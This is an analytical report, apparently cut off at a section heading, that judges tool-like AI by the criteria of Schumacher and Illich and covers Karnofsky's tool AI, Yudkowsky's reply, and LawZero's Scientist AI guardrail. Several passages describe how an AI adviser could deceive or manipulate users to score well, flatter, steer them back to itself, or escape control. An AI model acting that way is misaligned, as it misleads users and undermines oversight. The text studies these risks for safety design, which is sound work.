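# Judging tool-like AI by the criteria of the appropriate technology movement

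## The movement's criteria and the idea of tool AI

Appropriate technology is technology chosen to fit the means, skills and setting of the people who use it. The phrase also refers to the movement that promoted such technology from the 1960s to the 1980s, at first for poor countries and later for rich ones too. Its members built and spread tools such as hand pumps, small windmills and presses that turn earth into building blocks. They believed a good tool is one its users can control, afford, repair and do without. Tool AI is a newer idea, from the debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. A tool AI gives a person information or a result and leaves the decision and the action to that person. People usually contrast it with an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions itself.

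Advocates of appropriate technology and of tool AI both recommend machines that leave more control to their users, so it makes sense to ask the movement's questions about pumps and looms of AI systems too. But people may not adopt a design that meets the movement's criteria, or keep it working, and the movement's own record on both is poor.

### Schumacher and intermediate technology

E. F. Schumacher was a German-born British economist who spent more than twenty years at the National Coal Board and advised the government of Burma in the 1950s. He objected to the standard development policy of his day, which was to ship the latest industrial equipment to poor countries and wait for the modern sector to grow until it absorbed everybody. *Small is Beautiful* (Schumacher, 1973) describes how a typical poor country instead split into a "dual economy", with perhaps 15 per cent of its people in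 a modern sector in one or two big cities and the other 85 per cent in villages and small towns that received little of the investment. In his account, the new factories undercut the village workshops, and villagers who lost their trades moved to the cities, where there was no work for them either.

Schumacher's explanation starts from the cost of equipping one worker. He estimated that a workplace in the rich countries cost about one year's earnings, so a worker who saved a month's pay each year could own one after twelve years. Where a workplace costs ten years' earnings, saving at the same rate takes 120 years. Technology at that price cannot spread through ordinary saving, so outsiders have to keep paying for it. Schumacher put the average modern workplace at around £2,000, but in his argument he used symbolic figures of a "£1 technology" in the villages and a "£1,000 technology" in the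 industrial countries, with nothing in between.

Besides cost, Schumacher was concerned with what a modern plant depends on. He wrote that a visitor to an oil refinery sees only the tip of an iceberg. The refinery also needs a supply of crude, distribution for its products, finance, and schools to train its staff. If the surrounding country does not provide these, the plant either stops or depends on some other society. He had visited a textile mill in Africa whose manager was proud that it matched the most advanced in the world. The manager had automated it because workers new to industry make mistakes and the market wanted perfect cloth. As a result, the mill imported its machines, the managers and maintenance staff to run them, and even its raw material, because the local cotton was too short for top-quality yarn.

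Schumacher proposed intermediate technology, the missing "£100 technology" that would be much more productive than village tools and much cheaper than factory equipment. The Indian economist D. R. Gadgil, whom he quotes, saw three ways to develop it: improving a traditional technique, adapting an advanced one downwards, or designing something new to fit stated limits of cost and scale. The equipment would be simple enough to understand and suited to "maintenance and repair on the spot".

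Economists had a serious objection. Nicholas Kaldor argued that the most modern machinery yields more output per unit of capital, so a poor country that spreads its scarce capital over many cheap workplaces grows more slowly. Schumacher replied that output per unit of capital depends on how many hours a machine runs, and that advanced equipment on rural industrial estates stood idle most of the time for lack of finance, materials and transport. He added that the amount of capital isn't fixed, because unemployed people who are put to work making wheelbarrows are producing it. The first reply seems to me the better one, though he supported it with observation rather than figures on how much the equipment was used. His answer to a second complaint, that intermediate technology meant withholding the best from the poor, was much weaker. He wrote that this was the voice of people who were not in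 need, which may have been true of some of them but doesn't answer the complaint.

In *Small Is Beautiful*, E. F. Schumacher asked scientists and engineers for methods and equipment that are cheap enough for virtually everyone to have access to, suitable for small-scale application, and "compatible with man's need for creativity".

For the first requirement, he proposed that the average cost of a workplace should not exceed the yearly earnings of an able industrial worker. The same machine can therefore pass in a country with high wages and fail in one with low wages. He argued for small scale mostly because people understand the effects of their techniques only partly and learn by trial, and a mistake that one village makes stays small in relation to nature's power to recover. On the third requirement, which concerns the worker, he wrote in *Technology with a Human Face* that people enjoy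 nothing more than useful work with both hands and brains, and that in industrial society such work had become a luxury for those rich enough not to need a job.

An appropriate technology need not be simple or small. Peterson (2008), in *Appropriate Technology*, gives the example of a village that needs water. If the groundwater lies within ten metres of the surface, a hand or treadle pump will do, and local people can repair it. Between ten and fifty metres, they can still dig the well by hand but need an electric pump to raise the water. Below that, they need a drilling rig and a submersible pump. Willoughby (1990), in *Technology Choice*, reports work by A. K. N. Reddy and colleagues in Bangalore on digesters that make cooking gas from dung. Where a few landowners held most of the land, small digesters widened the gap between them and poor peasants, and larger ones owned jointly by groups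 of peasants would have helped the poor more. Willoughby therefore defines appropriateness as a fit between a technology and its physical and social setting at a given place and time, and treats it as a way of choosing technologies rather than a fixed list of approved devices.

### Illich's convivial tools

Ivan Illich, a social critic who ran seminars at a research centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico, focused on technology and power. While Schumacher worried about people who could not get modern tools, Illich worried at least as much, in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), about people who had them and could no longer live any other way. By "tool" he meant nearly anything that people design for a purpose, including factories, schools and laws.

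A convivial tool, in Illich's sense, is one that people can use for their own purposes without others controlling them through it. Anybody can use it easily, "as often or as seldom as desired". One person's use does not keep others from using it, nobody needs a certificate first, and nobody has to use it just because it exists. His example is the telephone. Anyone with a coin can call whomever they like and do business, declare love or pick a quarrel, and no official can decide in advance what they will say. A telephone network is advanced engineering, but Illich held that conviviality does not depend on how sophisticated a tool is.

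He also thought that a useful tool or institution can grow past the point where it helps. He described two turning points, which he called watersheds, and medicine is his most developed example. On his account, medicine passed the first around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. Much of the gain in those years came from cheap and simple means that ordinary people could understand and apply, such as clean water, soap, quinine and aspirin. By the mid-1950s medicine had passed the second watershed, though the profession still reported progress by standards it had set itself. Doctors were now treating illnesses that earlier treatment had caused, including infections by drug-resistant microbes, and spending heavily to prolong sick lives. Relatives who had once nursed the ill and the dying lost both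 the role and the confidence to fill it.

The general pattern, in which a tool first helps and then does harm past a second threshold, is easy to recognise, but that threshold is very hard to locate. Illich admitted this. He did not insist on his dates, and he wrote that society has no quantitative standard for adding up harms like loneliness and dependence. Without one, nobody can show whether a tool has crossed the threshold. He was also sometimes more confident than his evidence justified. In the same book, he wrote that the failure of the green revolution guaranteed that efforts to feed people would "escalate starvation by 1985", but no such general famine came.

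Radical monopoly, the third of Illich's ideas, is sharper and has lasted better. In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls a product. If Coca-Cola has the soft-drink market to itself, a thirsty person can still drink water. A radical monopoly exists when one *kind* of product becomes so dominant that people can no longer meet the need without it. Illich pointed to cars in Los Angeles. Motorways cut through neighbourhoods and took up land, distances grew, and walking and cycling stopped being practical, so people had to drive. Whether they drove Fords or Chevrolets made no difference, so more competition among car makers would not have solved the problem.

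Illich cared about the balance between tools that create the demands they serve and tools that help people pursue their own ends. He did not want anyone to apply his criteria mechanically. Even a convivial society could keep some trains, schools and television, and some electricity that isn't generated at home.

### The movement from 1965 to its decline

Schumacher recommended intermediate technology to India's Planning Commission in 1962 without success. In 1965 he presented a paper on the idea at a UNESCO conference in Santiago, Chile. He recalled that people ridiculed such proposals at the time. The paper became the basis of the Intermediate Technology Development Group, which he founded in London with George McRobie, Julia Porter, Mansur Hoda and others in 1965 (some accounts say 1966). Two years later the group published a buyers' guide to small-scale rural equipment and sold 7,000 copies.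 In 1968 it replaced "intermediate" with "appropriate", partly because critics thought the older word implied "second-rate".

Schumacher's and Illich's books both appeared in 1973, the year of the oil crisis. Peterson credits the crisis with much of the movement's take-off, since it made dependence on cheap fuel look like a weakness, and notes that the movement's message also suited a counterculture already tired of big industry. *In Pursuit of a Softer Path* (2019) traces the movement's beginnings in the United States to a handful of young countercultural Americans who were inspired by Schumacher in the late 1960s. In the rich countries, where few people lacked modern equipment, critics objected instead that large technology wasted resources, took the skill out of work and concentrated power.

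Official support followed quickly. The Inter-American Development Bank set up a committee on intermediate technology in 1976, and the World Health Organization started a programme in 1977. Also in 1977, the US Congress gave three million dollars to a new National Center for Appropriate Technology, and the OECD, a group of industrial countries, counted 680 organisations working in the field. By 1980 there were more than a thousand. *An Introduction to AT* (Greene, 1978) quotes the editor of a newsletter in the field, who thought appropriate technology was possibly "the most important revolution in human thought since the Renaissance".

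The movement was then close to its peak. By 1981 the US government had abolished the agency that funded the national centre, though the centre carried on with contract work for other departments. South American groups had built their own networks and designs, often under political repression, but *Technology For Autonomy And Resistance* recounts how they struggled with scarce money, indifferent scientific institutions and fading interest abroad. German and Dutch appropriate technology organisations later closed. Schumacher's group survives as the charity Practical Action. Paul Polak, who sold low-cost irrigation pumps to small farmers, wrote in *The Death of Appropriate Technology I* (2010) that the movement had "died peacefully in its sleep ten years ago". His subtitle, "If You Can't Sell it Don't Do it", gives his view of the cause.

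### Four questions and four layers

The movement produced many lists of criteria, some long. Four questions cover most of what Schumacher and Illich had in common and what each added to the other.

| Criterion | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| User control | Can people use the tool for ends they have chosen, when they choose, without others controlling them through it? | Illich, convivial tools |
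| Scale | Can a single user or a small community afford the tool and run it? | Schumacher, first and second requirements |
| Repairability | Can the people who rely on the tool find a fault and fix it where they are? | Schumacher, repair on the spot |
| Non-dependence | Can people still meet the need if the tool or its supplier goes away? | Schumacher on suppliers, Illich on radical monopoly |

The last row draws on both Schumacher and Illich because people can become dependent in two ways. Reworking the proverb about teaching a man to fish, Schumacher wrote that a man given fishing tackle will still depend on the giver for replacements unless he learns to make his own. Illich worried about losing the alternatives themselves, as when the footpath has gone or nobody remembers how to do the job by hand. Schumacher's example also shows that the questions are independent of one another, since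 a fisherman with donated tackle has full control over when, where and for what he fishes but still depends on the giver.

Illich also raises repairability, complaining that manufacturers had made modern cars impossible to repair with pliers and a screwdriver. The table has no separate row for Schumacher's requirement that technology leave room for creativity. Most of that requirement belongs under user control, and the fear that people lose skills they stop using belongs under non-dependence.

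A tool can meet the movement's criteria at one stage of its life and fail them at another. The telephone is Illich's model of a convivial tool when judged by what callers do with it, but its exchanges and cables form a system that callers can neither run nor repair. Illich conceded that somebody must administer that system centrally. A single verdict on the telephone as a whole would hide this difference.

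One can judge a technology separately at each stage of its life. *The Matrix of Convivial Technology* (Vetter, 2018) distinguishes four levels: materials, production, infrastructure and use. It is based on a study of groups in Germany that build things such as composting toilets and cargo bikes to openly shared plans. For a cargo bike, the levels would be the steel and rubber, the workshop that welds the frame, the roads and supply of spare parts, and the riding. Crossing the four levels with five values that the groups shared, such as accessibility and adaptability, gives a grid of twenty fields for users to fill in, though the levels are also useful without the values. The groups already favoured an economy that consumes less, so the grid reflects what such people value and is not evidence that tools which score well on it work better or last longer.

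Materials, production, infrastructure and use all apply to AI fairly easily. The materials are chips, electricity and data. Production is training the model, infrastructure is the computers and networks it runs on, and use is what a person does with its output.

### Karnofsky's map program

The term "tool AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a non-profit working on how to make superhuman AI safe. One of his objections, which a reader reposted separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent.

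His counter-example was Google Maps. The program plans routes far better than its user does, but it doesn't drive the car. It scores many possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings to get another, or ignore it.

Karnofsky then set out the difference as two short lists of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from a fixed body of data D, which action A would maximize some quantity P. An agent then carries out A, while a tool presents the calculation to a person in a usable form, including what A is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions also score well. He argued that programmers can write a tool wherever they can separate calculating an action from carrying it out. Such a program has no aim in the world that misleading its user would advance. It may misinterpret a question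 and rank the wrong answer first, but there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone on purpose.

A tool in this sense leaves the action to a person, and its second step includes showing alternatives and likely consequences. Software that printed one unexplained order for a person to carry out would satisfy only half of the definition, because it would take over most of the decision.

Karnofsky also distinguished tools from "oracles". In the institute's writings, an oracle was typically an agent that answered questions but still had a goal and had to be confined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, rejected this distinction. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he reclassified Karnofsky's proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle". According to a summary on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this exchange took place, he argued that tool AI would be about as hard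 to specify and make safe as an agent. Others have shared Karnofsky's doubt about the assumption that advanced AI will be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that studies of very advanced AI usually imagine a rational agent, a picture they borrow from an idealised model of human decision makers.

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that practically all software ran as a tool or could easily do so, but this part of his case has dated. Companies now sell AI agents as ordinary products, so a preference for tools counts against some of the products on the market. The line between tool and agent was never fixed. A systems administrator who commented on the original essay said he normally writes a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Similarly, when a map program is connected to a self-driving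 car, the same route calculation becomes part of an agent. "Tool" therefore describes how people have set a system up, and they can change the set-up later without changing the part that works out the answers.

### Non-agentic is not the same as bounded

A system is non-agentic if it leaves the acting to a person. It is bounded if its makers have deliberately limited its tasks, knowledge, running time or power to act. Many systems have only one of these properties, though people often mention them together.

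Another commenter on Karnofsky's argument gave two examples: the robot that cleaned his living room, and scripts that check on servers and send an email when something looks wrong. Both act without asking anyone, yet nobody worries about them. They are tightly bounded agents, since the robot can do nothing beyond one floor and the script can do little more than send its message.

Karnofsky had the reverse case in mind, a system that is non-agentic but hardly bounded at all. He was writing about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work, and he wanted it to run in tool mode. Such a system would advise on anything, using whatever data people gave it, but would never execute a plan. LessWrong defines tool AI in the same sense and notes that the term usually refers to general AI.

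The map program has both properties, so it is the tool most like the movement's pumps and looms. It handles one kind of question and leaves the driving to the driver. But Karnofsky's definition covers only the use layer. The driver can reject any route the program proposes, but the program's maps and scoring rules are stored on its supplier's computers. She cannot correct a road that is wrong on the map or keep last year's version if she preferred it.

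## User control: who sets the aim, who acts, who can change the system

User control needs three tests, because a driver may control the turns she takes but not the rule her map program uses to rank routes, or the program itself. The aim test identifies who decides what the system's results should serve. The action test identifies who carries out the steps that follow. The change test identifies who can alter, stop or withdraw the system.

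A non-agentic system passes the action test by definition, because a person does the acting, but many such systems fail the aim test, the change test or both.

### Whose control

According to Beinsteiner's *Conviviality, the Internet, and AI* (2020), one of Illich's criteria is that the user determines the tool's purpose, which is the aim test. The change test comes from another demand Beinsteiner finds in Illich, that people be able to shape the tools they live with, because a small group that designs everybody's tools can impose its habits and power on the rest.

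Recommendation lists on video and shopping sites pass the action test but fail the aim test. As with the map program, the software displays some options and a person picks one, but the company decides what the list ranks by, and an extra hour of viewing may suit the company better than the viewer. Beinsteiner cites Shoshana Zuboff's argument that such services are less tools for their users than means of changing behaviour that the companies offer to paying customers. Personalising the list doesn't solve this, because adjusting it to someone's past clicks doesn't give her any way to redesign it.

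The word "user" is also ambiguous, because the person who buys a machine is often not the person who operates it. The historian David Noble describes such a case in *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of automatic machine tools in the United States. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. For a long time, a skilled machinist read the drawing and guided the cutter by hand. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate the job. With "record-playback", the machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements on tape, then the machine repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the drawing into a list of coordinates, and the machinist loaded the tape and watched. The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Numerical control became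 the standard, and record-playback fell out of use.

Noble's explanation was that managers preferred the method that took decisions off the shop floor. *Convivial Fabrication* (Batra, Zunder and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 23 craftspeople, cites his history to show that a computational tool can have managers' priorities built into it. Managers' wish for control cannot be the whole explanation, since numerical control could also cut curved aircraft parts that no machinist could first make by hand. Still, the machinists lost much of their say over how to do the work, apart from any skill they lost later. This happened even though the machine was not an agent and made only the movements a programmer had specified in advance.

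The same machine gave control to the manager and took it from the machinist, so each test has to be applied to a specific person. AI that only gives advice can also shift control from workers to managers. Suppose a call centre's software suggests every reply, and managers discipline staff who depart from the suggestions. The worker still types the replies, but someone else has set the aim, and she cannot change the suggestions or switch them off.

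### O'Neill and colleagues' claim, and four systems

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, judge whether AI is convivial by who acts. They want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth as a goal, and they ask what kind of AI would suit such an economy. They conclude that AI can be convivial "when it operates as a tool", but not in an agentic form that diminishes human autonomy. They would therefore prioritise tool AI over agents that make decisions for people. They also favour tool AI for safety, because increasingly agentic AI may deceive people and permanently escape their control.

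Illich gives the claim some support. In a passage that Beinsteiner quotes, he wrote that people need tools to work with rather than tools that "work" for them, and an agent is a tool that works for someone. But the claim has two weak points, even before considering examples. O'Neill and colleagues define tool AI as "specialised systems that humans use to solve specific problems", which conflates being bounded with being non-agentic. A general chatbot that only answers questions is neither specialised nor an agent, so it fits neither of their categories. The phrase about diminishing autonomy is also ambiguous. If it covers only agents that do diminish autonomy, the claim is nearly true by definition and leaves open which agents those are.

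The stronger reading, that tools are convivial and agents are not, is the one worth testing. The table sorts four systems by whether they are agents and by whose computers they run on. GPT-4o is a model that OpenAI offered through its chatbot, ChatGPT. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, clicks, types and fills in forms in a web browser on OpenAI's computers. Whisper, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2022, turns recorded speech into text. OpenHands is an open-source program that lets a language model edit files and run commands, and Devstral is an open-weight model that the French company Mistral released for this kind of work.

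| | Non-agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted** | GPT-4o as a chatbot. The user acts on the answers. OpenAI can change or withdraw the model. | ChatGPT agent. The system takes the steps. OpenAI can change or withdraw it. |
| **Locally run** | Whisper. The user acts on the transcript. She keeps her copy whatever OpenAI does. | OpenHands with Devstral. The system takes the steps. The user can alter, stop or delete both parts. |

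If O'Neill and colleagues are right, only the systems in the left-hand column are convivial. Under the change test, the locally run systems pass and the hosted ones fail. The claim is right about Whisper, which passes both tests, and ChatGPT agent, which does worst, but it fits OpenHands and GPT-4o less well. Someone who runs OpenHands at home leaves the individual steps to it, but she chose the task and can rewrite the program or cut off its internet access. Someone who asks GPT-4o for advice takes every step herself, but she cannot inspect or keep the model.

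Neither of these users is better off in every respect. An agent can delete the wrong files before anyone looks, which a chatbot that only produces text cannot do. The action test is also a matter of degree, since ChatGPT agent asks for permission before certain steps, such as a purchase, and its user can interrupt it. But over a year or two, the user of a hosted chatbot faces a risk that the home user of OpenHands does not.

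That risk became real for GPT-4o's users on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Many subscribers protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its manner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, but in February 2026 the company withdrew it from ChatGPT again. Subscribers had some influence over OpenAI, at least for a few months, but the company made the decision each time, and the fact that the model was non-agentic did not protect them.

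Supplier control also lets a company fix a fault for all users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then reversed it for everyone within days. A company that has released a model for download cannot recall the copies, even if the fault is serious.

Elsewhere in their article, O'Neill and colleagues propose governing AI as a global commons and turning the core laboratories into collectively owned non-profits. This would give the public more say over how suppliers behave, which matters for the change test. It would not necessarily help an individual user, because a cooperative that hosts a model can withdraw it just as a company can. Illich thought legal ownership was secondary. Beinsteiner reports his view that nobody can meaningfully "own" some tools, because their features prevent anyone from controlling them.

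### Yudkowsky's objection to planning tools

A person who acts on a system's advice may still serve an aim that is not her own. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky depends on this possibility. He argues that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English, but not once somebody tries to write the program.

Karnofsky had also written his tool out as a few lines of code, in which a rule built from the user's request scored each outcome. Yudkowsky found four steps in this that nobody knew how to write: working out what the user wants, predicting consequences, searching for a good plan without trying every one, and explaining the result. The search step matters because no real planner can check every plan, so its recommendations depend partly on which plans are easy to reach with its search method, as well as on the score.

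Yudkowsky's argument relies most on the explaining step. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could work out unaided whether the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers might respond by scoring plans on how people react to them, but the choice of score then causes problems. If the score measures only outcomes, a false statement that leads the user to a good result scores higher than a true one that doesn't. If it measures the user's happiness, the program can raise its score by persuading the user to take drugs. He argued that preventing such failures takes the same expertise as making an agent safe, though he did not say that any one of them was certain.

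*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a subtler problem. Almost any plan goes better with a very capable adviser on hand, so plans that bring people back to the tool for more advice will tend to rank higher, even though nobody gave the tool a preference for being used.

The objection has little force against a route planner. The planner works on a fixed network of roads, the programmer can write the scoring rule in a line or two, and nothing in the program represents what the driver believes or feels. The problems Yudkowsky describes arise when the tool has to model people and choose among plans of every kind. They are a good reason to prefer bounded tools, and a much stronger objection to the general planner that Karnofsky had in mind.

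Part of the objection is also out of date, because language models now interpret ordinary requests well, which was one of the four steps nobody could write. The problem with scoring now arises in training. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which favours answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting flattery as a present-day case of "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. A model can show it even if it only answers questions. If the paper is right, making a system non-agentic requires changing its training as well as leaving out the power to act.

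### How Scientist AI works

Scientist AI is a design for a system with very broad knowledge and no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview, describes agency as depending on three things, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, which are a system's means of acting on the world. The design keeps the intelligence and limits the other two. In this report's terms, it is non-agentic but not bounded in what it knows.

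The original proposal was *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It had two main parts. A world model generates causal theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions on the basis of those theories. Both parts are Bayesian, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* specifies. That is, they keep many theories in play and give each one a probability, which rises or falls with the evidence. The probability of an answer is then an average over the theories:

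P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose a traveller has a fever, and the evidence makes influenza 70 per cent likely and malaria 30 per cent. If a malaria drug has a 2 per cent chance of helping with influenza and a 90 per cent chance with malaria, the probability that it will help is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 28 per cent. A system that considered only the most likely diagnosis would put it at 2 per cent.

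In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues develop this in much more detail and rename the parts. A Predictor estimates probabilities, and an Explainer proposes the explanations to average over. A Scaffold, ordinary code that people can read and audit, determines how the results are used.

Before training, the designers have to sort the data, a step they call contextualization. A chatbot learns from raw text what people tend to write next, including their boasts, lies and schemes. Scientist AI's data would separate facts from records of what somebody said. Measurements, the results of computations and proved theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as "this author wrote X", with a source and a date. Whether X is true becomes a hidden variable, and the Explainer must always include "X is true" among the possible reasons someone wrote it. A user can therefore ask whether a statement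 is true, not just what a person would be likely to say about it.

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x), which approximates the probability an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign after seeing the whole dataset. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. One pass through the neural network may be enough for simple questions. For harder ones, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, somewhat like the lines of a proof sketch, and the Predictor evaluates each one before combining them into an answer. The user can also see these statements.

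The main restriction is that training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of the training signal may depend on what happens in the world after the Predictor gives an answer. This is because a forecaster who can influence events can also be right by making the forecast come true. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers if somebody asks, but its trainers may not reward it for those effects, or even choose between two versions of it by comparing how they did after release. If the trainers later record what happened, they may use that record only in the dataset for a new training run.

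This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection. The Predictor doesn't rank plans, so nobody has to write a score for how the user should react. The system still needs a check, called the Guardrail, to decide which answers are too dangerous to give.

Before the Scaffold releases an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the chance of harm if the user receives the answer and the chance of the same harm if she doesn't. It converts both to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if the first exceeds the second by more than a threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work and a 30 per cent chance of harm if the user receives that figure, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction". If the risk without the answer were 1 per cent, releasing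 it would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold, from 1:99 to 3:7.

The same check can monitor agents. An agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability that the action causes harm, and the surrounding code blocks the action if that probability is above the threshold. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Iulian Serban, who directs the organization's research and development, calls the system the "ideal solution" for monitoring frontier AI.

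### The safety argument and LawZero's progress

A system trained in this way might still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of this, which has the form

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the Guardrail, would raise the probability of some specified harm above a set limit. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

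Everything then depends on C and R being small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many false reports of safety that all fit together, and very few random Predictors would produce that pattern. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards the pattern, so it could only spread by coincidence. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiments that would test them have only been proposed.

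The paper acknowledges several gaps. The bound does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that somebody builds on top of the Predictor. The bound measures safety against what the data support, and the data may not reveal a hazard. The Predictor might also contain knowledge that the Explainer cannot put into words, a problem the paper reduces but does not remove. The paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished method for sorting the data. This is probably the most important omission for Yudkowsky's challenge, because telling measurements from claims across everything people have written is the sort of step that is easy to state in English but hard to program.

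By late 2026 LawZero had published this theory and some experiments on other people's models, but had no Scientist AI product. In one experiment, listed on LawZero's *Recherche* page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while they processed a passage. The models could often identify the disturbed sentence with perfect accuracy. The experiment is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it does not test the Predictor.

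LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to *How to keep AI in check*, an admiring profile that Be Giant published in November 2026. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership on Canadian computing power. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Be Giant expects the first to be a guardrail for agents such as those built on Claude and Gemini.

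O'Neill and colleagues cite Scientist AI as the kind of non-agentic system they want. On the action test, they are right about the Predictor, but when used as a guardrail it becomes part of a system that acts, and LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions. The result of the aim test is mixed because users choose the questions, but designers choose which outcomes count as harmful and how much risk is too much. Be Giant writes that the guardrail will return control to the people who use and deploy AI, but this treats users and deployers as one group. A hospital that deploys it may be free to set the threshold, while a nurse there can only find out that the software has blocked something. The design does not determine the result of the change test. Whoever runs the Predictor can alter or withdraw it, so users of a hosted Scientist AI would be in the same position as GPT-4o's users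 in August 2025.

### Beinsteiner's objection about understanding

A user who has her own copy of a model and the right to change it may still not know what to change. Beinsteiner thinks this rules out much of AI as a convivial technology. On his reading, Illich wanted limits on technology chiefly so that people could understand how their tools work. When building or repairing a tool takes knowledge that the public can't get, the experts who have it gain power over everyone else.

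Some of this opacity is deliberate. Drawing on Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society*, Beinsteiner says companies hide their algorithms by locking up the code, invoking legal protection, or making the system so complicated that disclosure is useless. Free software is a good remedy for locked code and legal secrecy because anyone may read and modify the program. People who cannot write code can still join the community that argues over what the program should do, so Beinsteiner doesn't think everybody has to learn programming.

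This remedy does not work for machine learning, because nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows. A training procedure adjusts a very large number of parameters until the outputs are good, and someone who reads the parameters learns almost nothing about why a given input led to a given result. Beinsteiner looked at the methods available in 2020 for explaining such networks, including LIME, which repeatedly changes the input and records which changes affect the output. Following the media scholar Andreas Sudmann, he concluded that none of these methods really explained what went on inside the networks. In his view, until that changes, a convivial society should not use machine learning for any socially relevant decision.

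Some of his evidence is dated. He mentioned developers of a self-driving car who avoided machine learning because "you don't know what it learns", and companies now run driverless cars that depend on it. That shows people will accept opaque systems that perform well, but nobody has to understand a system to accept it, so his main objection still stands. The description "self-adapting" fits some systems better than others. A recommendation engine may keep adjusting to its users' clicks, but a model like Whisper stops adapting when training ends. A downloaded copy stays the same until somebody alters it, so its owner can at least learn how it tends to behave.

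She can also check its results without understanding how it works. If she doubts a transcript, she can play the recording again. The same was true of Illich's telephone, since callers who knew nothing about exchanges could hear whether they had reached the right person. Scientist AI would go further by showing the statements behind each probability, though users would still need to know enough about the subject to judge those statements, and the explanations might be incomplete.

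Beinsteiner has the stronger argument where results are hard to check. His examples include credit, insurance and predictive policing. A bank clerk who reads a risk score and turns down a loan is using a non-agentic system and makes the decision herself. But she cannot tell whether the score was right, because nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid. The applicant has even less control, since she did not set the aim or take the action and cannot change the system. A test that covers only users would also leave her out, because the user is the bank.

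## Scale: what a user or community can afford and run

Anyone may download and alter an open-weight model, but this is little use to someone whose computer cannot hold it. To pass the test of scale, a model must run on equipment that a user or small community can buy and keep working at a cost the results justify. Schumacher had a measure for the purchase cost, and the history of an Indian spinning wheel shows why running costs need a separate test.

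### Cost per workplace

Schumacher defined the level of a technology as its "equipment cost per workplace", meaning the price of the equipment one worker needs. His £1, £100 and £1,000 technologies are levels on that scale. The level doesn't depend on the size of the firm. In his view, a small workshop that spent £2,000 on each workplace was as unsuitable for a poor district as a large factory that spent the same.

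In a talk about India he used the measure to set a budget. He reckoned the country needed fifty million new jobs within ten years. National income was about £15,000 million a year, and he thought India would be lucky to set aside 5 per cent of it for equipping workers. That gave £7,500 million over the decade, or £150 a job. At £1,500 a job, the same money would equip only five million people. The estimate is rough because he assumed that growth in income and growth in population would cancel out. It also leaves out what the jobs produce.

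New methods could also keep the cost per workplace low. Schumacher cited newly designed "package plants" for making ammonia, which needed about $30,000 of investment per ton of capacity, compared with about $50,000 for a conventional plant with a larger total output.

### The Ambar Charkha

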